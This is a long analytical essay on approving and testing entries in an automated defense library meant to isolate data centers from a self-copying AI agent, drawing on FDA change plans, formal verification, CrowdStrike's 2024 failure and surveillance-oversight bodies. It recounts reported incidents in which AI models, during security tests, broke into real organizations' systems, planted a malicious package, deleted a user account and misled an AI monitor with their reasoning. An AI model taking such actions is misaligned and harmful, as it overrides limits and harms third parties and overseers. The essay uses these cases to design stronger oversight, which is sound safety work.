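Makers of medical devices can sometimes get changes approved before they make them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices that use AI. Along with the device, the manufacturer submits a plan that lists specific changes, explains how the company will develop and test each one and what results count as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those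 changes without applying again. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement.

The advance approval covers only what the plan describes. If a modified device fails the plan's performance criteria, for example, the company has departed from the plan and probably needs a new application for any significant change. Selling a device that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the agency can seek to have the device seized. The U.S. Code also requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get a poor device approved by promising to improve it later.

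Approvers of a response library could use such plans for routine adjustments. They might let the operators of entry 41 change the trigger's five-minute window to anything from three to six minutes, provided that each new setting passed a replay of past attacks and ordinary traffic. They should review the entry as if the operators had already chosen the most permissive setting. If the plan allowed a 60-minute block after six months without mistakes, the approvers would be authorizing a 60-minute entry from the start.

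The comparison is weaker where attackers are involved, because an attacker who learned of the plan could prepare for the planned settings. Illnesses aren't designed to exploit the next version of a device.

### Three variants of the isolation entry

Suppose the operators propose to shorten the isolation from 30 minutes to 15 and, because 15 minutes is so brief, to drop the rule that a second block within 24 hours needs a person's approval. This proposal widens the scope, even though the operators call it a restriction. As long as the trigger conditions held, the shield could block a center for 15 minutes, restore its links for a moment and block it again, which the original entry did not permit. Reviewers should separate the two changes. The shorter limit can take effect immediately, but repeated blocks without approval need a full review.

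The second variant keeps the 30-minute limit but has a new trigger, letting the shield act when an agent "appears to be preparing to copy itself." Reviewers can reuse the original assessment of what a 30-minute disconnection does to a center, but not the replay evidence, which tested a trigger that required a copy to start running elsewhere. Preparation is also harder to recognize, since engineers package software and reserve computing power for ordinary reasons. The change would probably fail even the nuclear rule's more lenient test because it makes wrongful disconnections considerably more likely.

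In the third variant, the shield erases any machine where it finds a copy of the agent. This is a new kind of action, and almost nothing in the original approval applies to it, although the proposers present it as an update to entry 41 because the trigger and purpose are the same. A time limit cannot bring back erased data, and the shield might destroy other customers' files along with the records that investigators need. The operators should submit it as a separate entry with its own evidence.

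OASIS's CACAO standard only recommends that a playbook's creator issue a new playbook after a "material change," and it lets the creator decide what is material. A library should give that decision to someone other than the proposer.

### Splitting and relabeling

A proposer who expects a large change to be rejected can divide it into small ones. If the library lets operators lengthen a time limit by up to 10 minutes without a full review, they could double entry 41's limit from 30 minutes to 60 in three 10-minute steps, each of which complies with the rule.

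The nuclear rule is vulnerable to this. The Code of Federal Regulations treats the plant's safety report as already including earlier changes that the operator evaluated under the same rule, so the operator compares each new change with the already altered plant. For illustration, if a 5% increase in the likelihood of an accident counted as minimal, 10 successive increases of that size would raise the likelihood by about 63%.

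Medical device law has a better approach. Some companies get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under an advance plan, the U.S. Code requires the comparison to use the version that FDA cleared or approved before those changes. FDA adds that a changed version can be used for comparison once the agency has cleared it in a later application, so the reference point moves only after a new review.

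That provision governs comparisons between devices, but a response library could adopt the same principle. Reviewers would compare each proposed version of an entry with the last version that received a full review, counting all changes made since. An increase from 30 minutes to 40 would pass without a full review, but a later increase to 50 would need one because it would exceed the reviewed limit of 30 by 20 minutes. Restrictions elsewhere in the entry would not offset the increase.

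Proposers can also split a change across entries. Entry 42 might allow another 30-minute isolation if the agent is still active when entry 41's block ends. Neither entry exceeds 30 minutes, but together they would take the center offline for an hour. Reviewers would miss this if they checked only entry 42's text. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance addressed a similar problem by asking manufacturers to explain how one modification affects another and to assess the collective impact of all of them (Sidley, 2023). Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the final version largely kept the draft's required components. Reviewers of a library should work out the maximum combined effect of all its entries on one target.

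The problem is harder to see when playbooks share instructions, because a CACAO playbook can call another playbook as one of its steps. Entry 41 might call a short routine that notifies the center's owner. If someone later added a command to that routine that shuts down machines, Entry 41 could shut them down even though its own text hadn't changed. Approvers can prevent this by approving fixed versions of every routine an entry calls and treating an edit to any of them as a change to the entry.

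Relabeling takes even less effort, because a proposer can describe a looser trigger as a correction, a setting or a trial. A new detection model may also widen an entry without anyone editing it. If one category of changes gets lighter checks, proposers have a reason to use its label, and the category may be more dangerous than it sounds. For instance, the security company CrowdStrike checked some data updates less strictly than updates to its program code, and one of those data updates crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

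The best protection is probably to compare what the shield would do before and after the change. The verifier could run both versions on the same recorded attacks, ordinary traffic and invented edge cases, and list every action that only the new version takes. Any unexplained item on that list would disprove the claim that the change is a restriction, but an empty list would be weaker evidence, because the test cases can't cover every future situation. The verifier should therefore also read the changed conditions and, if the class is still unclear, choose the one that requires more review.

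## Testing a response before approval

The people who drafted entry 41 want it to pass, so someone else should look for ways it could fail. This is the verifier's job. Before anyone approves an entry, the verifier should show four things:

- The entry works against its threat. Cutting a data center's outside links has to keep the agent from spreading.
- It does tolerable harm if something triggers it wrongly, which power companies also have to show for their automatic schemes.
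- It stops when people tell it to, even if it is halfway through acting or has lost contact with the control room.
- It doesn't clash with other entries.

Checking for clashes takes more work as the library grows, because any two entries might interfere with each other. A library of n entries contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling its size roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check. For example, 40 entries make 780 pairs and 80 entries make 3,160.

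Suppose the agent has stolen an incident handler's account. Entry 12 may suspend that account just after entry 41 has blocked everything except the handlers' channel. Both entries work as designed, but together they lock out the people who should take over.

Software can test thousands of combinations, but someone must first define what counts as a clash. The order of events can matter too. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security depends on how an agent behaves over time and across interacting components, so checking single actions is not enough. *CyberLLM* (2026) describes a vehicle defense system in which an AI may add steps to a fixed playbook, and a separate guard checks whether the whole plan is safe in combination and in sequence.

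### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every case within its assumptions, including cases that no tester would think of. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed this kind of guarantee for AI systems. Their approach has three parts: a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can audit. They argued that tests alone could not give the same confidence. For instance, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

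The proof holds only for the world model it assumes. If the model omits that a hospital keeps its records in a certain data center, someone could correctly prove that disconnecting the center harms no patients, but disconnecting it could still harm them.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said good world models "remain challenging to construct." *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models with measurable error that software can analyze formally, but presents this as a vision for future systems.

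Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of proving what the software around an AI will let it do. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, assume that the AI might request any action and prove that the software between it and the outside world carries out only permitted ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the AI's intentions or abilities. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents, and proved that it reads files only in a designated folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and a proof checker confirmed each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

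That kind of help could make proofs affordable for much more software, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Formal checks can also be fast enough to run before each action. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

This suits a response library well, because a library is also a list of permitted actions. A verifier could try to prove that the shield never takes an unlisted action, never isolates more than three centers at once and never isolates the same center twice in 24 hours without a person's approval.

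But Moon and Varshney's proof covers a simplified model of the software, which leaves out timing and what happens when several processes run at once. Both matter for entry 41. If two centers are already offline and two copies of the shield each calculate, at the same moment, that there is room for one more, four centers could end up offline even though each copy followed the rule. The proof also doesn't cover actions that bypass the software.

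A specification can also pass every check without constraining anything. In one of Moon and Varshney's experiments, the AI left a field of the model empty, so a safety condition about that field was automatically true. The specification passed the proof checker and three extra checks on its quality. Similarly, "no center on this list stays offline for more than 30 minutes" is always true if the shield never adds a center to the list. A verifier should therefore confirm that the shield adds centers to the list when it acts.

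*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any sound verification system cannot certify some cases, however much computing power it has, because those cases contain more information than the system can describe. This theoretical limit is probably a bigger problem for large AI models than for a list of 40 short entries. For entry 41, the more practical difficulty is that nobody has mathematically defined what an agent copying itself looks like in network traffic, so proof can't show that the trigger detects self-copying.

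### Simulation

A verifier can build an imitation network, attack it and see whether the proposed response helps. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested a system much like a small response library. Each of its AI agents comes with a file listing the actions it may request, and the surrounding software rejects any other request. The researchers ran 18 trials of a simulated attack, modeled on the methods of the ransomware group DarkSide, against a small company network.

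In 13 trials, the system blocked the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after the AI received its first instructions. The attack stayed on one machine and no files were lost. In the other five trials, the attack infected seven machines and stole four files. In four of these, the AI had analyzed the attack but had not written its report in the required form, so the software took no action. In the fifth, the AI did not confirm that malware was present.

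The results also depended heavily on the AI model. One model contained the attack in all six of its trials and another in only two of six. Operators who replace the model behind an entry should therefore test the entry again, even if its text stays the same.

Barbieri and colleagues repeated one attack scenario and ran no trials without an attack, so their experiment provides some evidence that the response works but none about how often the system would block innocent traffic. A simulated block also has only the effects its designers built in. In a real data center, cutting the outside links might disable a login service that the incident handlers need, but a simulation would show this only if it included that service.

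### Replaying past incidents

A verifier can feed recorded traffic to the trigger, instead of inventing traffic, and see when it fires. Entry 41's drafters already did this with a year of ordinary traffic, and added the exception for registered transfers after a backup job set off the trigger.

The trigger will pass a replay of the same year of records that its drafters used, because they wrote the exception to fit that year. The verifier needs records that the drafters haven't seen, ideally including some attacks that the operators held back for this test.

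Replay can also expose a trigger that an attacker could keep from firing with a plausible explanation. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic replayed incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. One monitor, also an AI, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst incident. It could read the model's reasoning, which described the real internet as a simulation, and accepted that description. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them. Entry 41's sensors should likewise evaluate an agent's actions and ignore its explanations.

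Replay is much less useful for testing the action itself. Once the shield cuts the links, a real attacker would try something else, which the recording can't show.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a trigger fires wrongly at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance that it never fires wrongly in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a wrongful firing, the verifier finds the 95% upper confidence limit on p by setting this chance to 5% and solving for p. The limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a wrongful firing.

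Many tests are too small to show that failures are very rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight public collections of prompts that test AI models for harmful answers. The largest had 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect score on it couldn't establish that the rate of harmful answers was below 1 in 1,000. A perfect score on 520 prompts shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 174.

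Even a low failure rate can add up to many failures. About 600 trials without a failure would show that an action fails less than once in 200 uses. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when an AI agent's actions can safely run without human approval, points out that at a rate of exactly one in 200, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average and at least one with 99.3% probability.

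The verifier also has to decide what counts as a trial. Suppose 200 data centers have joined the shield and each day at each center counts as one trial. The operators could collect 3,000 trials in 15 days. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean a wrongful disconnection somewhere every five days. To show that the whole shield makes fewer than one wrongful disconnection a year, they would need about 219,000 trials without one, which would take three years.

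Even that assumes the trials are independent. If all 200 centers install the same backup software on the same night, they may all trigger the entry together. Running one test many times has a similar weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) covers zero and near-zero results in AI companies' safety reports and reports that one, from OpenAI, came from repeated attempts at a single task. Such results may provide little evidence about other tasks.

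### Adversarial testing

The 3/n rule applies only to ordinary conditions. An attacker who learns how to set off the trigger can do so at will, however rarely it fires by accident. The verifier should therefore hire people to attack the entry, and AI agents can increasingly help them.

These testers should try both to get past the entry and to misuse it. They could fake sensor readings, register a malicious transfer as a backup, or exploit the limit of three isolated centers at once. For the last of these, they would fake attacks at three centers, then release the real agent at a fourth. The rule limits the harm from false alarms but also lets an attacker prevent the shield from isolating more centers, so the approvers need to know about this tradeoff before they choose the number.

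Testers who break an entry have found a definite flaw, but failing to break it shows only that they couldn't do so with the time and skill they had. Dalrymple and colleagues warned that a real adversary may be better at breaking it.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testing powerful AI agents can itself do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. The company's September assessment added a fourth incident. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet.

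In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude then used to get into the company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into a neighboring system, then stopped when it recognized that the system belonged to a real company.

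Anthropic at first described these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it was more critical. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing its task, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Verifiers should be equally careful about accepting an AI defender's explanation of its actions.

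The assessment also shows why the ability to stop an AI needs its own test. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder to stay within the task's limits, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the abort command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to abort seven more times during the test and also broke into a third party's machine. A shield's stop control should therefore cut off the AI's access to the equipment, so that stopping doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. The verifier should test that control at every stage of a response.

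These models had been instructed to attack, but a poorly isolated test would also be dangerous with a defender. If someone accidentally connected a practice network to the real one, a defender that worked perfectly could respond to a simulated attack by disconnecting a real hospital's data center.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists precautions that the company now asks outside testers to take. Testers should check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is possible, and use a monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because a statement that there is no access may be false. Shield testers should also keep any credentials that control real equipment out of the test environment.

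Even in a sealed environment, the AI may notice that it is being tested. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real system. An AI defender might also be reckless in a drill because nothing is at stake, or unusually careful because it knows that people are assessing it.

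### Silent running

Operators can avoid some of these problems by connecting an entry to real traffic without letting it act. The entry checks its trigger as usual and logs what it would have done. This is the best way to learn how often ordinary events would trigger it, because nobody has to guess what ordinary events look like.

But silent running doesn't test the action. No links go down, so the operators don't learn whether cutting them would have stopped an agent or how the cut would have affected a hospital. There may also be no attack during the trial period. Few operators will wait the three years it takes to rule out more than one mistake a year, so they need to limit the harm from each mistake, as entry 41 does with its timer.

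The people who read the reports may also make the entry look safer than it is. For example, if an engineer sees a large backup coming and registers it, the trigger won't fire. Perhaps nobody will do this once the entry runs unattended. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* likewise distinguishes an action's failure rate under human review from its failure rate without review, which is the one that matters.

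An entry that only reports information can still do damage, because its software runs on live machines. For example, the CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers in July 2024 was meant only to collect information.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sends two kinds of updates to Falcon, its security software. One changes the program, and the other, called Rapid Response Content, contains data specifying which behavior the existing program should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released program updates in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The company did not release Rapid Response Content in such stages.

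In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse certain channels through which Windows programs communicate. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this feature listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Automated tests missed the mismatch because all 12 test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never had to read the missing input. The feature also passed a stress test in March. CrowdStrike then released four updates that used the feature, and they worked because each also had a wildcard in the 21st field.

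On July 19 it released two more, and one of them required a specific match in the 21st field. The validator, the software that checks updates before release, passed this update because the definition it checked against listed 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the program looked for a 21st input in a list of 20 and read past the end into invalid memory. The program was running in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

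CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Machines that came online afterward weren't affected, but withdrawing the update didn't repair the ones that had crashed. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

CrowdStrike had several checks, but they all had the same flaw. The validator relied on the faulty definition, and both the tests and the earlier updates used a wildcard in the one field that mattered. CrowdStrike said it released the new updates partly because it trusted the validator and the earlier updates had succeeded. Another 3,000 updates with a wildcard in that field would also have worked, and the 3/n rule would have given a false sense of safety. A verifier should count a trial as evidence only if it tests the part that might fail.

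CrowdStrike changed its process at several points:

- When engineers build the program, a new check compares the number of inputs it supplies with the number in the definition.
- The program now checks the length of the list before reading from it, so the same error can no longer crash Windows.
- Automated tests use a specific match in every field.
- The company planned new validator checks for August 19 to reject updates that use more inputs than the program supplies.
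- CrowdStrike tests each new update of this type individually before release, instead of relying on the test it ran when it introduced the feature.
- Updates go to a small group of machines first and then to successively larger ones, with time to collect data between stages. Customers can also choose when and where to receive them.

It also hired two outside companies to review its code. Testing a specific match in the last field would have revealed this error. Staged release is more broadly useful because it limits the damage from errors nobody thought to test for.

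### Staged release

The operators of a shield with 200 centers might first activate entry 41 at only two of them. If a flaw then made the trigger fire constantly, no more than two centers could lose their links. With the entry active at all 200, the shield could isolate 144 centers in a day, three at a time for half an hour each, without breaking any of its limits.

A small first stage is good at catching flaws that appear quickly, as CrowdStrike's did, but it usually misses rare ones. If the entry fires wrongly once in 1,000 days at each center, a month at two centers has only about a 6% chance of revealing this. The first stage also can't show what happens when several centers go offline together and their customers all switch to the remaining ones. An attacker who has found a weakness may also wait until every center uses the entry.

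Real attacks are rare, so the entry may also never fire during the first stage. The operators should hold drills at centers that agree to them. They could cut a center's links at an announced time, ask the incident handlers to work through the remaining channel, and order the shield to restore the links after 10 minutes. In another drill, they could switch off the shield itself and check that the center's own timer restores the links after 30 minutes. They should begin with centers that serve no hospitals, but eventually include one that does, with staff ready to work from paper records, so that they learn how isolation affects a hospital before the first real one.

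Each new stage is an expansion. As with other changes approved in advance, the approvers can authorize all the stages at once if they review the entry as though it already covered all 200 centers. They should decide what counts as passing each stage before it begins, because operators who set the standard after seeing the results can nearly always choose one the entry meets. An entry that misses the standard should return to silent running automatically, so that nobody has to argue for switching it off.

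## Who must approve an addition

Suppose entry 41 passes its tests. The verifier finds that the entry keeps the agent from spreading, that the timer works, and that the shield will probably disconnect the wrong data center about once a year across all 200. Someone still has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable. More testing won't settle the question, because the answer depends on how much a hospital that relies on one of those centers could lose and how much everyone else gains when the shield stops an agent early.

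An approver makes that judgment, is accountable for it, and needs the right to make it. An engineer may be quite sure that one mistake a year is worth accepting and still have no right to impose it on a hospital's patients. That right could come from a law, or from the agreement that the centers' owners signed when they joined the shield. Patients did not sign that agreement, so a public body should probably have a say in any entry that can hurt people who never joined.

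### Keeping the three roles apart

Neither the proposer nor the verifier should approve a draft. A verifier who also approves will tend to treat a passed test as the decision, and one who wants the entry can choose easier tests. A separate approver can ask for another test, or refuse an entry that passed them all. Approvers can also accept a known weakness, such as the three-center limit that lets an attacker use up the shield's allowance with fake attacks, as long as they note it in the written approval.

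The proposer, verifier and approver need more than separate job titles. If all three report to the shield's director of operations, who owns entry 41, a director who wants the entry approved can pressure them all. The verifier should therefore work for the approvers, and the approvers should have their own budget and fixed terms so that nobody can dismiss them for refusing.

### One official, a vote or a veto

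The simplest arrangement is for one accountable official to approve each addition. According to the news site CJME, Canada's intelligence commissioner, Simon Noël, approves or denies key national security activities and issued 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year since the post began. The shield's operators add about 12 entries a year, so one person could study each closely, and everyone would know whom to blame. But an attacker or an impatient government would need to deceive, bribe or frighten only one person.

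A k-of-n vote, in which any k of n approvers must agree, removes that weakness, and the emergency councils of some blockchains work this way. It also allows approvals when some members are ill or on holiday. But each member can assume that the others read the proposal carefully. And if all the members are security engineers, they may all underestimate the harm that an outage does to a clinic.

The shield's founders could instead require agreement from each of several constituencies, such as the operators, the hospitals, the cloud providers and the participating governments. A proposal that moves risk from one group to another would then need the consent of the group taking on the risk. This is slower, and a group can withhold its consent to get something unrelated. For example, a cloud provider might agree to entry 41 only if the operators dropped a complaint about the provider's security.

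A narrower option is to give a veto only to those who would bear the harm. Hospitals could block an expansion that might cut off their records, but they would have no vote on an entry that only affects cloud providers' test machines. Hospitals have the strongest reason to look for wrongful disconnections and often know best what one would do. However, a hospital that vetoes entry 41 also prevents the shield from protecting everyone else against an agent running in the hospital's data center. The veto could cover only the hospital's own site, but then an attacker would learn where the shield will not act. Either way, the veto should apply only to expansions, since nobody should need a hospital's permission to narrow an entry.

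These arrangements can be combined. A five-member panel might need four votes, one of which must come from the hospitals' representative.

### The arithmetic of five approvers

Suppose each of five approvers judges independently, with a 20% chance of passing a bad proposal and a 90% chance of passing a good one. These figures are invented to help compare thresholds.

If each approver passes a proposal with probability p, the chance that at least four of five pass it is 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. The first term covers the five ways in which exactly one approver can object, and the second covers unanimous approval. For a bad proposal, p is 0.2 and the total is 0.0064 + 0.00032, or about 0.67%. That chance rises to 5.8% if three votes are enough and falls to 0.03% if all five must agree. A good proposal passes 99% of the time with a threshold of three, 92% with four and 59% with five.

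The three-vote rule is better than a single approver at both blocking bad proposals and passing good ones, since one person alone would pass 20% of bad proposals and only 90% of good ones. Suppose the operators submit 12 proposals a year, of which three are bad. If four votes are required, a bad entry gets through about once in 50 years, and the panel wrongly rejects a good one about every 16 months. If all five are required, almost no bad entries get through, but the panel rejects nearly four of the nine good proposals each year. Operators who lose that many good entries will start looking for ways around the panel.

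Proposers can resubmit any rejected proposal, good or bad. If the approvers judged it afresh each time, a bad proposal would have a 26% chance of passing a three-vote panel at least once in five attempts, and about a 3% chance with a four-vote panel. The panel should therefore reconsider a proposal only if its text or the evidence has changed.

### When all five read the same false evidence

Real approvers are not fully independent because they usually read the same file. Suppose that for one in ten bad proposals, false evidence convinces all five approvers. The evidence might come from a sensor that an attacker controls, or from a replay that left out difficult cases. For the other nine, the approvers judge independently as before. A panel that requires four votes then passes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0067, or about 10.6%, of bad proposals. In the example, this means a bad entry is added roughly every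 three years instead of every 50.

Requiring more approvals barely helps. Even a unanimous vote lowers the figure only to 10.0%, and a hundred approvers reading the same file would do no better. But halving the chance of false evidence would lower the four-vote panel's figure to 5.6%.

Another option is to give one approver a separate source of evidence. This approver might employ investigators who collect raw records from the data centers without going through the operators. Suppose the false file doesn't influence this approver, who still has a 20% chance of passing a bad proposal, and that this person's vote must be among the four. The panel then passes about 2.5% of bad proposals and 85% of good ones, both much better than the unanimous panel's rates.

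| Votes needed | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed, independent judgments | Bad proposals passed, shared false evidence one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver alone | 90% | 20% | 28% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.67% | 10.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 4 of 5, including one with separate evidence | 85% | 0.54% | 2.5% |

If everyone on the panel relies on one source, the panel will pass bad proposals at least as often as that source misleads them all. This minimum does not depend on the invented probabilities, although the exact figures do.

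Shared errors of this kind happen in serious institutions. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog* (Martin, 2026) describes one at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An unusual internet application made GCHQ's method for identifying unknown suspects from their communications unreliable, and GCHQ did not know. The agency wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism, and officers stopped people at ports or airports five times, detained them and copied their devices. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees British surveillance, concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. A second official who checked the names against GCHQ's own analysis would probably have agreed with the first, although these were border stops rather than votes on a proposal.

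The case in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* is closer to a vote, because judges were involved. One false account from MI5, the domestic security service, appeared in three sets of legal proceedings. Involving more judges gave little protection because they all depended on MI5 for the facts.

For entry 41, the approvers should ask where each piece of evidence came from before asking how many people have checked it. The drafters' evidence includes sensor records from four centers, but if the operators collected and summarized all of them, the approvers have only one source.

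### Japan's commission

Japan recently decided who must approve a government break-in to stop a cyberattack, the closest legal parallel to automatic defense. Under its 2025 active cyber defense law, police and the armed forces can enter a server that attackers are using and disable it. This power takes effect on October 1, 2026, according to *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (Jxck, 2026), a blog post that explains the law. This power belongs to the same part of police law that lets an officer disarm someone waving a knife, so the police don't need a court warrant. Instead, specially trained officers need approval from an independent commission on cyber communications, though they may notify it afterward if the matter is urgent enough.

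Other officials are involved in some cases. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*, written before the bill became law, lists prior consultation with the foreign minister if the server is abroad. The prime minister can authorize the armed forces to act against sophisticated foreign attacks on the government or critical infrastructure, again subject to outside approval. The foreign minister's role resembles a constituency's, since an operation that seems sensible to the police may cause a diplomatic dispute.

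The same commission will approve government access to communications data without the companies' consent, a power due to start by autumn 2027. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, some of this access is allowed only if other methods would have difficulty detecting the attack. Entry 41's drafters had to answer a similar question about existing alternatives. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* connects the independent commission to the secrecy of communications, which Japan's constitution guarantees. People who might lose that secrecy can't take part in each decision, so the commission acts on their behalf.

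The commission approves operations individually, while the approvers of entry 41 would authorize every future use at once. In Japan, the legislature made the decision most like adding an entry when it decided what kinds of operation the commission could approve.

It may soon face another such decision. The law lets the government collect data only on communications that begin or end abroad, but some members of the governing party want to include communications within Japan. The minister in charge of cybersecurity, Toshiharu Furukawa, said on November 10 that the government was about to start studying the idea, according to 日本時事新聞's *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」 古川サイバー担当相* (2026). Politicians are already discussing this expansion, though the original power has not yet come into use. Shield founders should likewise keep the approvers of individual entries from expanding their own authority.

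Japan's arrangement is two months old, and according to Jxck the authorities don't announce operations to disable servers, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

### Britain's double lock

The UK government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* describes a "double lock" on warrants for the more intrusive surveillance powers. A minister or police chief cannot issue one until an independent Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, has approved it. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, while the judge does not run the operation or stand for election.

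The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires a judicial commissioner to review the minister's conclusions that a warrant is necessary and that the intrusion is proportionate to its purpose. The commissioner applies the principles a court would use in judicial review, which usually means asking whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, with closer scrutiny when human rights are at stake. This makes the second lock weaker than a second independent decision. A shield's approvers should decide for themselves whether the harm is acceptable, since nobody comparable to an elected minister has already done so.

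A commissioner who refuses a hacking warrant must give written reasons, and the applicant may then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide. This is a sensible form of appeal because the applicant gets one more hearing, before a named person, and can't keep trying different judges until one agrees.

The judges rarely refuse applications. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts 13 refusals across all the powers they reviewed. In the two largest categories, warrants to intercept particular targets' communications or hack their devices, the judges considered 6,095 applications and refused nine, or about one in 680. They asked for outside clarification 93 times, and approved most of those cases after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s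 2023 Annual Report* (2025) also describes few refusals in 2023 and earlier years.

### What a high approval rate means

Such a rate could mean that the judges approve almost anything, or that the agencies know what the judges will accept and their own lawyers stop weak applications before a judge sees them. The number of refusals doesn't show which explanation is right. Approvers who pass 998 of 1,000 proposals may have caught every bad one if only two were bad, but they caught at most two if 100 were bad.

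The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears US government requests for surveillance in national security cases, has a very different approval record depending on how applications are counted. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified eight. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which supports the federal courts, also counts draft applications that the government dropped after learning that the court would refuse them, and changes that the court required at the draft stage. In its figures for the same year, which also cover physical searches, the court granted 157 of 257 applications (61%) as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

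The gap arises because the government has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a hearing. The court's staff and judges can object during that week, and the government can fix or withdraw the draft. By the time it files a final application, the government usually knows whether the court will approve it.

These figures are fairly good evidence that the court doesn't just sign whatever it receives, but weaker evidence that it catches the applications it should. The courts' office counts both serious modifications, such as shortening the surveillance, and modest ones, such as adding a reporting requirement. It leaves out cases where the court's questions led the government to add facts to its application, so the figures may also understate the court's influence. If an application contains a convincing falsehood, the court may approve it unchanged, and it will look like a success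 in either count. U.S. Congress' *HR 7901* (2026), a House bill, would help by requiring annual reports on whether applications are accurate and complete.

The court also normally hears only the government's side, a problem that a shield's approvers could avoid. It can appoint outside advisers, and for a new or significant question of law it must do so unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The court and its appeals court made seven such appointments, of five people, in 2024, a year with 352 applications. With only 12 additions a year to the shield, it would be practical to give every expansion an opponent who has access to the evidence and whose job is to argue for refusal.

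Most of these cases, like the British and Japanese ones, concern particular targets. The closest match to a library entry is a certification under Section 702 of the surveillance law, which covers a category of intelligence collection abroad. The court reviews the rules for that collection, and the government then chooses individual targets without returning for approval. In 2024 the court ruled on three certifications and modified the orders for all three. Three cases are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with the idea that judges should examine a standing permission more closely than a single use.

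Approvers should also be willing to approve a request in part or with changes, as the court often does. They might approve entry 41 only for centers without hospital records, or for 10 minutes instead of 30. A panel that can only accept or reject a draft will sometimes accept too much because the alternative is no defense at all.

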